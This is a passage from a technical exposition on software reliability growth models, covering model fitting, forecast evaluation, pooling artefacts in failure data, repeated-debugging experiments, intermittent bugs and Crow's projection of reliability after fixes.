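All the intensity curves in the family are completely monotone, which means that the curve falls, the fall becomes less steep, that levelling-off itself slows down, and so on, with successive derivatives alternating in sign forever. Each term λe^(−λ*t*) has this property, so a sum of such terms does too. Conversely, Miller also proved that practically any completely monotone curve that falls to zero is the intensity of some collection of defects.

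This test rules out some curves. A model in which the intensity first rises, perhaps because reports arrive late, cannot describe the prompt removal of independent defects. The curve 1/(*t*² + 2*t* + 2) cannot either. It looks like an ordinary decline, but its fourth derivative has the wrong sign at small *t*. Passing the test does not prove that defects were removed, because the rate of first sightings passes even if nobody repaired the program.

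### Conditions the models need

The discovery times are exponential only if the program is used in a steady way. Miller showed that successive inputs need not be independent, as long as the program keeps returning to a common starting state and the defect rarely causes a failure. But a test team that works through a program feature by feature will meet new defects with each feature, so the failure intensity may jump even though nobody has changed the code.

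Defects are not independent when they interact, as Migneault saw at NASA. One defect may also hide another by crashing the program before it reaches the second defect's code. Fixing the first then exposes failures that nobody could have predicted from the earlier record.

The condition about repairs is the one most often broken in practice. Goel and Okumoto adapted the Jelinski-Moranda model to allow for fixes that sometimes fail. If a fix works with probability *p*, the expected intensity after *i* fixes is φ(*N* − *pi*). With ten defects and an 80% success rate, five fixes reduce the expected intensity to 6φ, compared with 5φ if every fix works. The variant still assumes that a failed fix does no harm and that nobody adds code. A program under active development gains defects as well as losing them, so *N* has no fixed value to estimate.

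### One record, several forecasts

Fitting the models to the earlier record of ten failures in 1,000 hours shows how much their forecasts can differ. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed record most probable. For the Goel-Okumoto model, φ must satisfy

1/φ − *T*/(e^(φ*T*) − 1) = the mean failure time

and *N* is then *n*/(1 − e^(−φ*T*)). The mean failure time is 279.5 hours, which gives φ = 0.0030 per hour and *N* = 10.5. For the power law, the estimate of *b* is 0.51, as before, and the present intensity is *nb*/*T*. The table adds the Musa-Okumoto model and a constant rate for comparison. The third column is the reciprocal of the estimated intensity at 1,000 hours.

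| Model | Log-likelihood | Mean time between failures now (hours) | Expected failures in next 1,000 hours | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | −56.1 | 100 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| Power law | −53.2 | 196 | 4.2 | 1.4% |
| Musa-Okumoto | −52.5 | 320 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Goel-Okumoto | −52.9 | 650 | 0.5 | 62% |

All three growth models fit the record clearly better than a constant rate does. An extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 1.9 to be significant at the 5% level, and here the increase is about 3. The growth models fit about equally well, with the record only about twice as probable under the best as under the worst, but their forecasts for the next 1,000 hours differ almost ninefold.

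The curves are close over the observed data and separate afterwards. The Goel-Okumoto fit has half a defect left on average, so its intensity must soon approach zero, whereas the power law assumes an unlimited number of increasingly rare defects. A finite number of defects limits how high the intensity can be at a given time. A single defect with rate λ contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the expected intensity at time *t*, and this is greatest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*). A program that began with *N* defects therefore has an expected intensity of at most *N*/(e*t*), whatever their rates. The power law's estimate of 0.0051 per hour at 1,000 hours would require at least 14 initial defects. A good reason to believe that the program began with only 11 would rule out that estimate, but it would have to come from outside the failure record.

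More observation would also help. No failures in the next 1,000 hours would make the power-law fit look very poor, and four would make the Goel-Okumoto fit look just as poor. A team that has to decide before then can only report the range.

### Why the number of remaining defects is so hard to estimate

The Jelinski-Moranda model gives an even more optimistic estimate for the same ten failures. Its *N* must be a whole number, and the most likely value is 10, which would mean the program has no defects left and would never fail again. With φ refitted each time, the record is about half as probable with 11 defects as with 10, and about a fifth as probable with 13. The data are therefore also consistent with one or two remaining defects, which the single best estimate doesn't reflect. We cannot even tell from one record whether *N* is a fixed number, as Jelinski and Moranda assumed, or a random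 one, as Goel and Okumoto did.

The estimate can also fail in the opposite direction. Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh prove in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem* that the Jelinski-Moranda estimate of *N* is infinite whenever the failure times add up to *T*(*n* + 1)/2 or more. This happens when the record shows no decline, with the average failure coming at least slightly later than the middle of the period. The model then fits the data best with an infinite number of defects, each with a negligible failure rate. The ten failure times add up to 2,795, well below the limit of 5,500.

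Real records do cross that limit. Finkelstein and colleagues applied the model to a set of software failure records that Musa had collected, and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the total number of defects. Five of their results show the range:

| Defects found | Estimated total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 55 | 54 to 71 |
| 136 | 141 | 136 to 161 |
| 831 | 1,758 | 1,327 to 2,929 |
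| 196 | 435 | 264 to 26,515 |
| 192 | infinite | 450 to infinite |

The average failure came 45.3% of the way through the period in the second-to-last record and 50.8% of the way through in the last. That small difference raises the estimate from 435 defects to infinity, even though both projects had found nearly 200. The intervals are deliberately cautious, but they are calculated assuming the model's equal rates are correct, so they don't account for any error from choosing the wrong model.

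Undiscovered defects leave no direct trace in the record, so an analyst can infer them only from how quickly the discovery of others slows. A few defects with moderate rates produce almost the same early failures as a great many with tiny rates. A longer record helps, but the estimate of *N* settles on the true value only once every defect has appeared.

Forecasting failures over a stated period is better for most decisions. The Musa-Okumoto and power-law models assume infinitely many defects and still give usable forecasts, because nearly all of them are too rare to matter. A forecast can also be checked later against what happened.

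### Checking the forecasts

A model can fit past failures well and still predict badly. Miller therefore recommends judging the whole procedure, from the choice of model to the final forecast, by its predictions. The simplest check is to fit the model to the early part of the record and compare its predictions with the rest. The ten-failure system failed eight times in the first 500 hours and twice in the next 500. Fitted to the first eight failures, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts 1.0 failures in the second period, the Musa-Okumoto model 2.2 and the power law 4.1. The record is invented, so this result is not evidence for the Musa-Okumoto model, but the same check can be used on a real record.

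A team can use more of the data by refitting the model after every failure and predicting the time to the next one. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) took this approach in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* because different models can give very different answers on the same data. Their techniques help users decide which model to trust for a particular program, rather than identify the best model in general.

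For each gap, the model predicts a distribution of possible lengths, and *u* is the probability it assigned to a gap no longer than the one that occurred. If the predictions are right, the *u* values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is too optimistic, real gaps tend to be shorter than predicted and the values cluster near 0. A u-plot sorts the values and compares them with an even spread, and the largest deviation measures the model's bias.

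A model whose predictions are too optimistic early in the record and too pessimistic later may still produce a good u-plot, because the errors cancel out. The y-plot keeps the values in their original order, so it can show that the model does not capture the trend.

The third check is the prequential likelihood. It takes the probability density the model gave to each gap before the gap occurred, evaluates it at the gap's actual length, and multiplies the results. Dividing one model's product by another's shows which predicted better. Unlike the u-plot, this comparison penalises forecasts that fluctuate erratically from one failure to the next, even if they are right on average.

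In predicting each of the last five gaps in the ten-failure record, the fitted power law has *u* values of 0.88, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.82, so it was too pessimistic every time. The fitted Goel-Okumoto model's values are closer to 0.5, at 0.76, 0.65, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.54. Yet the prequential likelihood is higher for the power law by a factor of about 1.3, while the ordinary likelihood of the full record is higher for Goel-Okumoto by about the same factor. Five predictions are far too few to establish which model is better.

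Analysts can also use the u-plot to correct a model. If past gaps have consistently been longer than predicted, Keiller and Littlewood's adaptive method lengthens the next predicted gap to match. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, calls it somewhat surprising that this works. Miller reports that the adapted predictions tend to be at least as good as the originals and are often significantly better.

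### How well the models have predicted

*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) reprints two papers that measure these errors. In one, Keiller and Miller took failure records from 20 programs and cut each at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its running time in steps of 10%. At each cut, they fitted six curves and predicted the number of failures in the rest of the record.

| Curve | Average bias | Average size of error |
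|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | +36% | 65% |
| Goel-Okumoto | −20% | 71% |
| Power law | +114% | 122% |

The error measure makes the ranking less reliable. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount, so the measure favors Goel-Okumoto over the power law, even though forecasting too low is usually the more dangerous mistake. The size of the errors is more useful than the ranking. Even with only the last tenth of the running time left to predict, the Musa-Okumoto forecasts were off by an average of 40%.

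Keiller and Miller also tried eight automatic rules for choosing among the six curves, some based on how well each curve fitted and others on how well it had predicted so far. The rules' average errors were between 76% and 96%, so a team would have done better to use the Musa-Okumoto curve every time. This suggests that u-plots and prequential likelihoods can't be relied on to pick the right model unaided, though they remain useful for exposing a bad one. Keiller and Miller found the models helpful for planning the maintenance of moderately reliable software, but warned against relying on them for safety-critical programs because they sometimes predict that no more failures will occur.

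In the other paper, Sofer and Miller used simulation to measure how much of the error comes from choosing the wrong curve, which real records can't show. They generated 400 artificial records from each of 16 known curves, with 40 failures expected per record, and predicted the number of failures in a further period a quarter as long as the original. For one power-law curve, the true expected number was 3.8, but the Goel-Okumoto model predicted an average of 1.4. For one exponential curve, the true expected number was 3.2, but the power law predicted 6.7. In both cases, a model of the right type came within about 1% on average. Choosing the wrong curve therefore causes large prediction errors even with four times as many failures as in the ten-failure record.

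An alternative is to fit the data without choosing a formula. This method finds the completely monotone curve closest to the data and extends it forward in ways that keep it completely monotone. It predicted 4.5 failures in the first case and 4.7 in the second, both too high but with much smaller errors than the mismatched formulas. In most of the simulations it came second to the correct model, so it is a sensible default when the correct model is unknown. It still assumes that the intensity is completely monotone, so it depends on the same conditions about use and repairs.

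### Outages of machine-learning services

These models date from a time when programmers finished a program, tested it and then released it. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, asks whether the models suit services that change every day or week. The data are seven years of monthly outage counts for machine-learning services that billions of people use. Outages became much rarer after about 40 months, but the monthly counts still had spikes.

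Yim argues that growth models with a fixed stock of defects do not fit such a service, because developers keep adding defects while removing others and operational mistakes also cause outages. The argument is sound, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions to the outage data and concluded that models with one parameter are too simple. But the Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and power-law models all have two parameters, and Yim fitted none of them to the outages. The monthly data also did little to separate the candidates, since even a uniform distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 98%.

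The study then compared four ways of forecasting the next month's count directly. The three simple methods were repeating last month's count, averaging recent months, and fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier ones. The fourth was TimesFM, a neural network already trained on large collections of time series. Over six years of test data, TimesFM did best, but its average error was only 1.3% lower than that of a six-month moving average. Its squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 12.4% lower. In the last two years, when the counts were steadier, the best moving average beat the best version of TimesFM by 13%.

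Yim also split the outages by cause, using the reports that engineers write after each incident. About 43% had one or more of eight named causes. Experiments on the live service were the most common, at 18.6% of all outages, while machine learning faults accounted for 2.9%. No single forecasting method was best for every cause. For outages due to experiments, all three methods produced forecasts of the final year's total that stayed within 9% of the actual figure. These forecasts were made at the start of that year and updated monthly.

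The comparison left out the growth models, so it cannot show whether they would have forecast these outages better or worse. The forecasters it did include need no assumption about defects. A moving average, for example, follows the count down whether engineers are fixing the service or running fewer experiments on it, so an accurate forecast from one is not evidence that fixes caused the decline.

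## Ruling out other causes of a falling failure rate

In 1963 Frank Proschan published the failure records of 17 air-conditioning systems on Boeing 720 airliners. When he pooled the times between failures, he found a falling hazard, meaning that a system seemed less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it had run since its last repair. This is odd because wear should make a system more likely to fail the longer it runs.

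Lindqvist reports that Proschan ran the Mann test on each system separately, combined the results and found no significant trend. A similar test on the pooled gaps between failures rejected the hypothesis that all the systems shared one constant rate, with a p-value of 0.7%. Proschan concluded that each system failed at a constant rate, but that the rate differed from plane to plane.

The 17 systems came from only 13 planes, because the analysis counts a plane as a new system after a major overhaul. The data in Lindqvist (2005), in *Lecture Week 10 Supplement*, show why this is sensible. On plane 7908 the average gap between failures fell from 142 hours before the overhaul to 35 hours after it, although an overhaul ought to make failures less frequent.

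### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

A pool of units with different failure rates is called a mixture, and a short proof shows that its hazard can only fall or stay level if each unit's own rate is constant. A unit with rate λ is still running at time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). The hazard of the pool is therefore

*h*(*t*) = (mean of λe^(−λ*t*)) / (mean of e^(−λ*t*))

where both means are over all the units at the start. This ratio is the average rate among the units still running. Differentiating it gives

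*h*′(*t*) = −(variance of λ among the units still running)

A variance is never negative, so the hazard never rises, and it falls for as long as the survivors differ.

Suppose half the units fail at 0.1 per hour and half at 0.01, and nobody repairs them.

| Hours | Units still running | Weak units among them | Pooled hazard, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 20 | 48% | 14% | 0.023 |
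| 50 | 31% | 1% | 0.011 |

The hazard drops by four-fifths although no unit has changed. The weak units have simply left the pool.

Air conditioners go back into service after a repair, so the weak ones stay in the pool. If operators repair every unit in the example, the pool keeps failing at 0.055 per unit-hour. The falling hazard appears only when an analyst pools the gaps between failures. Weak units supply ten of every eleven gaps, nearly all of them short, while the long gaps come mostly from sound units. In a long record, the hazard calculated from the pooled gaps falls from 0.092 per hour at the start of a gap to 0.019 at 50 hours. Plotting failures against operating time avoids this mistake, provided the same units stay under observation throughout.

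Mixing can even hide deterioration. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, show that when two groups of units have hazards that change with time, the slope of the pooled hazard is the average slope among the survivors minus the variance of their hazards. The pooled hazard therefore falls whenever that variance exceeds the average slope. In one of their examples, 95% of the units have a hazard that grows exponentially and the other 5% have a low constant one. The pooled hazard starts to fall when only about a tenth of the deteriorating units have failed.

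Something similar may have happened with the air conditioners. Like Proschan, Lindqvist found that the planes had different failure rates. In his later model of the fleet, the standard deviation of the rates was about a third of the mean. The model also showed the slight worsening mentioned earlier, with the estimated failure intensity rising by about 12% with each doubling of operating time. The pooled gaps therefore suggested improvement even though the fleet was, if anything, getting worse. Proschan may have missed this because he tested each system separately and each had few failures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, use a model in which the gaps tend to grow or shrink by a constant factor. They find failures coming closer together on plane 7912 and further apart on plane 7913, although Lindqvist saw no trend in a plot of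 plane 7913's failures.

Pooling also discards the order of the gaps, so it can hide or reverse a trend, as in the earlier example of Systems A and B. Lindqvist credits a 1984 book by Ascher and Feingold with simple examples of this mistake. *Spurious exponentiality observed when incorrectly fitting a distribution to nonstationary data* describes records that look like a constant-rate Poisson process because of it.

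An analyst needs several failures from each unit to recognise a mixture. In a mixture, the units that failed most in the first half of the record should also fail most in the second, while each unit's own rate stays roughly level. If each unit fails only once and is then removed, as a light bulb is, the analyst cannot tell from the failure times alone whether the units are a mixture or each becomes more reliable as it runs.

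### Changed use, avoided triggers and missing reports

Dividing failures by exposure corrects for how much people use a system, but not for what they do with it. Suppose an ordering system fails on 5% of wholesale orders and 0.1% of retail orders, and handles 10,000 orders a month. In January, 1,000 of the orders are wholesale and about 59 orders fail. In June, only 100 are wholesale and about 15 fail. Failures per order have dropped by three-quarters, although the failure rate for each type of order is unchanged.

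When use has changed but the program has not, the mix of inputs shifts while the failure rate for each kind of input stays the same. Applying June's two rates to January's mix gives 59 failures again, so none of the decline came from the program. This correction works only if the log distinguishes the kinds of input that fail at different rates. If the failures came from one unusual type of wholesale order, an analyst who separated only wholesale from retail might still miss a change in use.

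In an experiment at Boeing, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984, *Software Reliability*) retested the original versions of two programs for earth-satellite calculations. The earlier tests had used locations spread evenly over the globe, and the new tests used more locations near the equator. One defect that had caused failures in the first program never appeared in 50 new debugging runs, even though nobody had removed it beforehand. The change of inputs is the likely reason, but a defect that rarely causes failures could also stay hidden by luck.

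Users may change their inputs when they learn what causes a failure. Clerks who know that the invoicing program miscalculates tax on orders of more than 99 items may start splitting large orders in two. Their failures stop, but the defect remains. Order sizes will then bunch just below 100, and new clerks who haven't learned the workaround will keep hitting the failure at the old rate. Re-entering an old order of 120 items will still produce the wrong tax.

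A team can detect reduced reporting by comparing user reports with automatic logs. Suppose a system logs 40 crashes in each of two quarters, and users report 20 of them in the first quarter and 8 in the second. Reports have fallen by 60%, but only because users now report one crash in five instead of one in two. Reports of minor failures will usually fall faster than reports of serious ones. Some failures, such as a wrong tax figure, aren't logged automatically. For these, the team can check a random sample of outputs in each period and compare the error rates.

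These causes can coincide with real repairs, as when a team fixes one defect in the same month that customers learn to avoid another. Tracking failures separately for each defect helps distinguish the two, because a fix should stop the failures from its own defect without affecting unrelated ones. If every kind of failure becomes rarer on the same day, a change in use or reporting is a better explanation than the repair of one defect.

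### What a single debugging history cannot decide

Even when debugging caused the decline, one failure record is not enough to determine whether the initial number of defects, *N*, was fixed, as in the Jelinski-Moranda model, or drawn from a Poisson distribution, as in the Goel-Okumoto model. Miller explained why in the 1985 report.

Suppose *n* defects have caused failures by time *T*. Under both models, the *n* failure times then behave like independent draws, sorted into order, from the distribution

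*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−φ*t*)) / (1 − e^(−φ*T*))

The number of defects at the start, *N*, has cancelled out, so the failure times help to estimate φ, the rate of each defect, but not to determine whether *N* was fixed or random. The only remaining evidence is the count *n*, a single draw from a binomial distribution under the fixed-*N* model and from a Poisson distribution under the random-*N* model. With the mean unknown, one draw isn't enough to tell which distribution it came from. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of models that share a failure curve and differ only in whether *N* is fixed or random, and to any rule for when to stop watching that depends only on the failures so far.

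Comparing many programs would in principle settle the question. If each program started with exactly 12 defects and testing found 95% of them on average, the number found per program would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the starting number followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12, the standard deviation would be about 3.4. In practice, programmers differ too much for such a clean comparison, and most teams have only one program.

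Miller gives a weaker result about the defects' failure rates. These rates might be fixed, or they might have been drawn at random when somebody wrote the program. Engineers could measure every rate as precisely as they liked by debugging the same program over and over. But they would still have only one set of rates, and if any pattern of rates is allowed, they could not tell from one set whether it was fixed or drawn at random.

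The distinction can affect a forecast if the team has outside information. Suppose it has found 10 defects after testing long enough to find 95% of them on average. If it knows that the program started with exactly 12, two are left. If it knows only that the number of defects in such programs follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12, it should expect 0.6 to be left, however many it has found. Without such knowledge, the team cannot tell from the record which calculation is right.

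Despite Miller's argument, one can still test whether the failure rate fell and, with enough failures, distinguish models with differently shaped curves, such as the exponential and the power law. Both models assume that the fixes worked. Miller's argument doesn't affect that assumption, which can be tested with a log of repeat failures.

A trend test may need a great many failures to detect a falling failure rate. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) compares artificial failures, generated at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time over 100 units, with a Musa-Okumoto curve whose intensity halves over the same period, from 0.68 to 0.34. The scatter in the data was at least as large as the difference between the two models, and both would probably have passed a statistical test. For the next 100 units, the constant rate predicts 50 failures and the curve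 about 27. If the intensity had halved in this way, the Laplace test would have detected it less than a third of the time.

### Debugging the same program fifty times

Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, debugged each program repeatedly from the same starting point so that they did not have to rely on a single debugging history. Two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. The 1984 study added three more programmers, a fourth problem and a second programming language.

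Each program first had to compile and pass a fixed set of test cases. The experimenters then fed it random inputs and compared its outputs with those of an older program that people had used for some time. When the program failed, they identified, numbered and corrected the defect, then continued testing. A run ended when they met a defect that would have taken too much work to fix or reached a limit on the number of inputs. They then restored the original program, defects included, and started again with new random inputs. They did this 50 times for each program.

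Nagel and colleagues estimated a defect's failure probability by dividing the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of inputs tried before it appeared. Runs in which the defect never appeared still added their inputs to the total. In program D3, the most common of the 15 defects caused a failure on about one input in two, and the rarest on about one in 250,000.

The order in which defects appeared varied from run to run. In one program, the most common defect appeared first in 47 of the 50 runs, and three others appeared first once each. A team that debugged the program only once would have seen only one order.

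The failure probability generally fell as the experimenters fixed more defects. For one of the satellite programs, retested with more inputs near the equator, it went down at every stage:

| Defects fixed | Chance of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.30% |
| 5 | 0.22% |

In D3, by contrast, the estimate rose from 0.033% to 0.076% between the seventh and eighth fixes. Only 15 of the 50 runs contributed to the last figure, so it is weak evidence that the eighth fix did harm.

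The first study found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line as the number of fixes grew, so each fix removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining failure rate. Based on the lines that Butler and Finelli fitted to the six original programs, the average fix cut the failure probability by 42% in one program but by 97% in another. Both studies also found that the program failed at a nearly constant rate between fixes, though the second found small departures from this.

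These experiments are unusually good evidence that removing defects lowers the failure rate. The experimenters knew exactly what they had changed, drew every input from the same distribution and checked every output automatically, so a change in use or unreported failures cannot explain the decline. Fifty repetitions also make luck an unlikely explanation. However, the programs were small, and each was written by one person to a fixed specification.

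Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) lists replications of this work by Dunham and Pierce and by Dunham and Lauterbach, and notes that replication is rare in software engineering. *An experiment in software reliability* reports a later NASA experiment on radar-tracking programs, which again produced an approximately straight line and very different rates for individual defects.

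### Replaying failures and fixing the workload

A company can rarely afford to debug its product 50 times, but it can save the inputs that caused failures and run them again on both the old and new versions. Suppose a team has saved 200 of these inputs and the new version handles 190 correctly. If the old version now handles 150 correctly, perhaps because the original failures depended on timing or on the state of a database, the update accounts for a net gain of only 40.

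Replaying old failures can't reveal new defects, so the team should include a sample of inputs that the old version handled correctly. The update may have broken some of them. The team should also try new inputs similar to the ones that failed, because a fix may work only for the reported case. For example, a programmer might correct the invoicing program's tax calculation for the 120-item order that a customer complained about, but leave it wrong for an order of 130 items.

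Running both versions on the same recorded workload, such as all the orders from one week in March, keeps changes in use from affecting the comparison. The result holds for that workload, so if customers have since changed what they order, the team needs to weight the results for each kind of order by its current share of orders.

Replays also omit any conditions that weren't recorded. A saved order, for example, may not include how busy the server was or what another user was doing at the time. Comparing live systems is more convincing for failures that depend on such conditions.

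### Leaving some systems unfixed

Suppose a firm runs 40 similar servers and installs a fix on 20 of them, chosen at random. In the month before the fix, each group has 120 failures. In the month after, the fixed group has 48 and the other has 80, with equal use in both.

Failures fell by 60% on the fixed servers, but they also fell by a third on the unfixed servers, for reasons unrelated to the fix. Comparing the 48 failures on the fixed servers with the 80 on the unfixed servers puts the effect of the fix at a 40% reduction. If the fix had done nothing, the 128 failures would have split about evenly between the groups. Assuming that failures occur independently, a split at least this uneven would then occur only about 0.6% of the time.

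Without random selection, engineers would tend to fix the worst servers first, and a server that had an unusually bad month will probably have a better one next month even if nobody touches it. The two groups also must not affect each other. If all 40 servers share a database and the fix reduces the load on it, the unfixed servers will improve too, and the comparison will understate the benefit.

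Leaving a known defect in place lets it keep causing failures, which would be indefensible if the defect were dangerous. A staged release avoids much of this problem. Most firms don't update every machine on the same day, so they can randomize the order of updates and use the machines still waiting as the comparison group.

### Planting known defects

When testers find fewer defects, the program may have fewer left or the testers may have become less effective. One way to tell is to plant defects and count how many the testers find.

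Suppose a team plants 20 defects in a program before each of two rounds of testing. In the first round, the testers find 15 of the planted defects and 30 real ones. They have found 75% of the planted defects, so if real ones are equally easy to find, the program had about 40 real defects. After the team fixes the 30, about 10 should be left. In the second round, the testers find only 8 real defects.

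If they also find 14 of the 20 newly planted defects, their detection rate is still 70%, and finding 8 real defects implies that about 11 were present, close to the 10 expected if the fixes worked. If they find only 4 of the planted defects, their detection rate has dropped to 20%, and finding 8 real ones implies that about 40 were present, so weaker testing could explain the whole decline.

The estimates are rough with so few planted defects. Finding 4 out of 20 is consistent with a detection rate of about 6% to 44%, and therefore with 18 to 140 real defects. More fundamentally, planted defects have to be as hard to find as real ones, and the failure rates in the Boeing experiments differed by factors of up to 100,000. People who invent defects will probably choose ones that show up fairly easily, so the method is better at detecting a change in the quality of testing than at counting the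 rarest defects. The team also has to remember to remove the planted defects afterwards.

### Intermittent bugs

Replay is simplest when the same input always causes the same failure. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classify the defects found in the on-board software of 18 space missions. They use "Bohrbug" for a defect that engineers can easily isolate and remove during testing, and "Mandelbug" for one that seems to behave chaotically. A Mandelbug may cause a failure on one run but not on the next, even with the same input.

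A race condition is a typical example. Suppose an online shop has one copy of a book left. For each order, its program reads the stock figure, checks that it is above zero and writes back a figure one lower. If the program reads the figure for a second order before writing the new one for the first, it finds one copy in stock both times and the shop sells the same copy twice. Repeating the two orders a second apart produces no failure.

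The time between reading and writing might be 50 milliseconds. If a popular item gets 600 orders an hour at random moments, about one order in 120 is followed by another within that time, which makes 5 collisions an hour. At 300 orders an hour, there are 1.25. Halving the traffic cuts collisions per hour by three-quarters and collisions per order by half, so dividing collisions by the number of orders does not fully correct for a quiet month.

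Like the invoicing failures, the collisions look random but have a removable cause. They stop if a programmer makes each order wait until the previous one has finished with the stock figure.

Operators can make visible failures of this kind rarer without finding the cause. Grottke and colleagues note that a simple retry may be enough after such a failure. If each attempt fails independently with probability 2%, one automatic retry reduces the chance of a visible failure to 0.04%, although the defect remains. Logging retries can reveal this, because their number stays steady while visible failures fall.

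Some Mandelbugs are related to aging. For instance, a program that never releases some of the memory it uses becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. Restarting it regularly prevents many of these failures. If the hazard grows in proportion to the time since the last restart, restarting twice as often halves the average failure rate. An analyst who knows when the restarts happened can check whether the remaining failures still occur mostly after long runs.

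Testing a repair to an intermittent bug takes many runs. If an input makes the old version fail 10% of the time, the new version has to run 29 times without a failure before a useless repair would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. If the old version fails 1% of the time, the number is 299. The team has to estimate the old version's failure rate from fresh runs, because counting the failure that drew attention to the input would inflate the estimate. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by controlling the timing. If they add a pause of several seconds between reading the stock figure and writing it back, two nearly simultaneous orders will collide almost every time in the old version. If the repair works, the orders will not collide in the new version even with the pause.

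It also makes sense to test for a trend in each type of failure separately, as Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2012) did for eight missions in *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions*. Suppose a system has 30 failures from repeatable bugs and 10 from intermittent ones in its first year, then 5 and 10 in its second. The total has dropped from 40 to 15, but the number of intermittent failures hasn't changed, and they now make up two-thirds of the total.

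## Estimating the failures that fixes will not remove

The system in the last example would still have 10 intermittent failures a year if engineers fixed every repeatable bug. Those 10 are its failure floor, the part of the failure intensity that the available fixes do not remove. The growth models described earlier do not include a floor, so a manager who relies on them may promise improvements that the team cannot deliver.

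### Crow's projection

Military engineers often test a prototype and hold all repairs until the test phase ends. Before testing again, they want to estimate how reliable the repaired system will be. Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, dates the best-known method, by Crow, to 1982.

In the method described in the Department of Defense handbook, the analyst first sorts the failure types into two classes. The team will not fix A types, perhaps because the fault is in a component it bought ready-made. It will fix B types if they appear during the test. A fix rarely removes a failure type completely, so the analyst also needs a fix effectiveness for each B type, which is the fraction of its failure rate that the fix removes. If the effectiveness is 0.7, 30% of the rate remains.

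The repaired system will also have B types that the test did not reveal. Their combined rate, *h*, is the sum Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ*T*) from the earlier discussion of first sightings, where *T* is the length of the test. New B types are also appearing at this rate when the test ends, so the analyst can estimate *h* from the dates of first sightings. Crow fits a power law with exponent *b* to those dates and, if *m* B types have appeared, estimates *h* as *mb*/*T*.

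The projected failure intensity after the fixes is

(*A* + Σ(1 − *d*ᵢ)*n*ᵢ) / *T* + *dh*

where *A* is the number of A failures, *n*ᵢ is the number of failures of B type *i*, *d*ᵢ is the effectiveness of its fix and *d* is the average effectiveness. It may seem odd to multiply *h* by *d*, since nobody has fixed the unseen types. But the B failures in the test estimate the rate of all B types together, seen and unseen, so the sum has already given the unseen types a discount they have not earned. Adding *dh* takes it back.

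In a hypothetical 1,000-hour test, a system has 4 A failures and 10 B failures. The B failures are of six types, of which one occurs four times, another twice and the other four once each. The effectiveness is 0.7 throughout and *b* is 0.6.

| Part of the failure intensity | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A types | 4/1,000 | 0.0040 |
| B types after a 70% reduction | 0.3 × 10/1,000 | 0.0030 |
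| Correction for unseen B types | 0.7 × 6 × 0.6/1,000 | 0.0025 |
| Total after the fixes | | 0.0095 |

The fixes remove about a third of the original rate of 0.014 per hour. If testing continued until every B type had appeared and received a fix of the same quality, the correction would fall to zero and the rate would reach 0.007 per hour, the failure floor. Reliability engineers usually take the reciprocal of this rate and call it the growth potential, which here is an average of 143 hours between failures.

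Estimating *h* does not require the power law. A B type appears exactly once in the test with probability λᵢ*T*e^(−λᵢ*T*), so the expected number of B types seen once is *hT*. Dividing the observed number by *T* therefore estimates *h*. In the example, this gives 4/1,000, or 0.004 per hour, close to the power law's 0.0036.

The two estimates of *h* disagree more in the handbook's example, a simulated 400-hour test with 10 A failures and 32 failures from 16 B types. The failure intensity is 0.105 per hour before the fixes. The handbook's projection is 0.066 after them, and its limit is 0.045. The projection uses the power-law estimate of *h*, 0.030 per hour. Only six B types appeared exactly once, however, which suggests an *h* of 0.015 and a projection of 0.055. With so few types, neither estimate of *h* is precise.

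### Conditions on the test

Crow's original method requires the team to delay every fix until the test is over. Each failure type then keeps a constant rate during the test, and so does the whole system, so a trend test should find no trend. Because nothing has been repaired, a falling failure rate may indicate a problem with the data. ReliaSoft's *Crow Extended*, a software manual, advises users who find a trend to check whether the test conditions or the definition of a failure changed.

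Crow later extended the method to tests in which the team fixes some types immediately and others at the end. The extension fits a power law to all the failures together. A falling power law approaches zero, but the A types keep failing at a constant rate. If they account for a large share of the failures, the fitted total rate can fall below the rate of the unfixed types alone, which is impossible. The handbook acknowledges this problem.

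Choosing which fixes to delay can also distort the result. Teams tend to fix the types that appear early and postpone those that appear late. The delayed types then seem to turn up mainly towards the end of the test, which makes the estimate of *h* wrong.

### Who chooses the effectiveness

Analysts usually estimate the effectiveness of a fix by engineering judgement, according to *Discrete Reliability Projection* (Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding, 2014). ReliaSoft suggests starting from an effectiveness of 0.7, which it gives as the average found in practice, or 0.4 for a more cautious estimate. It also recommends testing a fix before assigning it a value.

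The choice makes a considerable difference in the 1,000-hour example:

| Assumed effectiveness | Rate after the fixes, per hour | Limit, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 | 0.0095 | 0.0070 |
| 0.9 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
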